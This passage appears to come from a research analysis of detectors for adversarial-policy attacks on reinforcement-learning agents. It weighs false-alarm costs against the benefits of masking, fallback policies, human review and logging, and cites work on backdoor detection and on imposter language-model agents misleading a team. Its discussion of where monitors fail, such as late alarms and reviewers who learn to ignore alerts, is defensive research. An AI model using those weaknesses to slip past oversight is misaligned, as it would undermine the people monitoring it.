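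A false alarm rate of 2.6% can lower the win rate against normal goalkeepers by at most 2.6 points, even if every false alarm turns a certain win into a certain loss. The gain against adversaries was 17.2 points per game, which already accounts for missed and late alarms. The next table combines this gain with different assumptions about the loss from false alarms.

| Assumption | Average loss per benign game | Break-even share of adversaries |
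|---|---|---|
| Each false alarm costs 31 points | 0.8 points | 4.5% |
| Each false alarm turns a win into a loss | 2.6 points | 13% |
| Each costs 31 points, and a tenth of benign goalkeepers are unfamiliar and flagged 90% of the time | 3.5 points | 17% |

These shares are much higher than the 1% and 4% calculated earlier because the measured gain is much smaller, averaging 17 points per adversarial game. The win rates from You Shall Not Pass imply an average gain of 79 points at the same detection rate. The new figures are probably more realistic for Kick and Defend, although they still use the 31 points from another game.

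The version that used observations raised no false alarms in its games against normal goalkeepers and gained 16.8 points against adversaries, so it would be worth using against those goalkeepers even if adversaries were very rare. The result is little evidence of how it would perform against goalkeepers it had never faced.

### How a late alarm changes the calculation

An alarm halfway through a game can affect only what happens afterwards. Suppose that a true alarm, because of its timing, keeps a share $a$ of masking's full benefit, and a false alarm keeps a share $b$ of the full cost. The condition becomes

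$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{f}{t}\times\frac{31\,b}{85\,a}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the break-even share does not change, but the net gain or loss is smaller. With 2% adversaries and no unfamiliar opponents, halving both would reduce the net gain from 78 wins per 10,000 games to 39. If true alarms kept half their benefit while false alarms did as much harm as before, the break-even share would double to about 2%. An alarm raised after the runner has fallen has no benefit.

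In Caulfield Curley and colleagues' recorded test games, correct alarms came on average 36% of the way through the game, and the only false alarm came at 76%. If false alarms generally come that late, they do less harm than the simple formula implies, but a single game is very weak evidence.

Their kicker also kept masking until the end of the game, so an early false alarm would handicap it for nearly the whole game. Removing the mask once the opponent behaves normally again would probably shorten the handicap, but the detector would need to monitor a second copy of the victim's network that received the real observations and whose actions were ignored. The masked victim's own activations no longer depend on what the opponent does, except through physical contact, so they can't show whether the opponent is still behaving strangely.

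### Other responses to an alarm

The table compares several responses, using win rates from You Shall Not Pass where they exist.

| Response | Lost on a false alarm | Gained on a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 31 points | 85 points |
| Switching to a retrained runner | About 10 points | About 76 points against the adversary used in retraining |
| Stopping the game and accepting a loss | 53 points | Nothing, and the runner gives up its 14% chance of winning |
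| Asking a person to review the game | The reviewer's time and any delay | Depends on whether the reviewer can act in time |
| Logging only | Storage and later reading time | Nothing in the current game |

Gleave and colleagues suggested that a victim could switch to a conservative policy when a density model detects an attack, but they did not build one. Their retrained runner is an obvious candidate. It does only slightly worse than the original against the normal blocker, so switching to it would help overall if more than about 12% of alarms were true. But its advantage is against the adversary it was retrained on, and repeating the attack produced a new adversary that beats it. Masking might also be less effective against the new adversary, which wins by tripping the runner.

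How much an agent loses by switching to a cautious policy depends on how good its usual policy is. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) reports results for control tasks with no opponent, in which an agent can switch from a learned policy to a fallback. In a pendulum task, the fallback scored −373 on average, where higher is better. A poor learned policy scored −1,096, so an unnecessary switch to the fallback would have raised the score. A well-trained policy scored −341, so the same switch would have lowered the score by 32 points, which is small given how much both scores varied. The fallback always reached the goal, while the well-trained policy did so in only 77% of trials. For an operator who cares more about avoiding failure than about the average score, a false alarm might do no harm in this task.

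An operator can use a fallback often if it performs well enough. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a power-grid study, used an uncertainty score to decide when a conventional optimiser should take over from a learned policy. At the more sensitive setting, the optimiser controlled 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost from breaking the grid's operating limits. At the less sensitive setting, it controlled 61.5% and removed 88.0%. The extra alarms brought a modest benefit, which would be worthwhile only if running the optimiser took few resources. Using a fallback in most games would make less sense for a runner whose fallback loses 31 points against a normal blocker.

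An alarm could also block single actions instead of changing how the victim plays for the rest of the game. Guo and Huang designed their backdoor detector with this use in mind. Against one recent attack on two Atari games, it caught 75% to 80% of affected timesteps but also flagged about 10% of normal ones. Their main experiments measure only detection, so it is unclear how many points the victim would lose if its actions were replaced at those normal timesteps.

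Stopping after an alarm makes sense only where it is better than losing. A runner that stops forfeits the game, so it gains nothing even from a true alarm, but a robot in a factory may be able to stop safely and resume later. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists unnecessary shutdowns and operators who learn to ignore alerts among the harms of false alarms.

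That second effect matters most for human review. With 1% adversaries and the mix of unfamiliar opponents assumed above, a reviewer would see about 12 false alarms for every true one. If the reviewer dismissed half of all alarms unread, the effective detection rate would fall from 92% to 46%. The robot games last at most a few hundred timesteps, so a person could probably review alarms only after the game. Reviewing alarms during play is more practical in a slow game such as Go.

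A warning can do harm even when the detector is right. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, studied teams of four language-model agents that discussed and voted on chess moves. A separate model read their messages, not their activations, and estimated the probability that each agent was an imposter trying to mislead the others. The researchers measured the team's median final advantage over 20 games in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn).

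| Condition | Median final advantage |
|---|---|
| No imposter, no detector | +198 |
| No imposter, agents see the detector's estimates | +93 |
| Strong imposter, no detector | −284.5 |
| Strong imposter, agents see the detector's estimates | +30.5 |
| Strong imposter, detector silently removes suspects | +262 |

With no imposter present, the detector nearly always correctly gave every agent a zero probability of being the imposter. The team still played worse, partly because agents took a teammate's low probability as a sign of competence. Agents who had backed the best move against the majority gave in 85% of the time after seeing the probabilities, compared with 31% without them. Silent removal avoided this problem and wrongly removed only one honest agent in all the games with the strong imposter. However, Le Mercier and colleagues did not test silent removal in games without an imposter,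 where every removal would have been a mistake.

Logging is the safest choice when false alarms are common or the available responses are poor. It can't save the current game, but it can collect examples of a new attack for retraining. It also lets an operator measure the false alarm rate on real opponents before connecting the alarm to anything that affects play.

### Attackers who react to the defence

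All these calculations treat the share of adversaries as fixed, but attackers may give up if masking makes their attacks fail. Adversaries would then be rarer, and a larger share of alarms would be false. The detector might look useless while it was deterring attacks, and switching it off could bring the attackers back.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) builds such reactions into a detector's design. An attacker falsifies traffic data to lengthen journeys, and a defender tries to detect the false data. The defender's payoff includes a penalty for false alarms, and training repeatedly finds each side's best response to the other's current mix of strategies. The same approach could work for a game-playing victim, with the penalty set to the drop in win rate against benign opponents caused by the victim's response to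 an alarm. For Kick and Defend, someone would first have to measure that drop.
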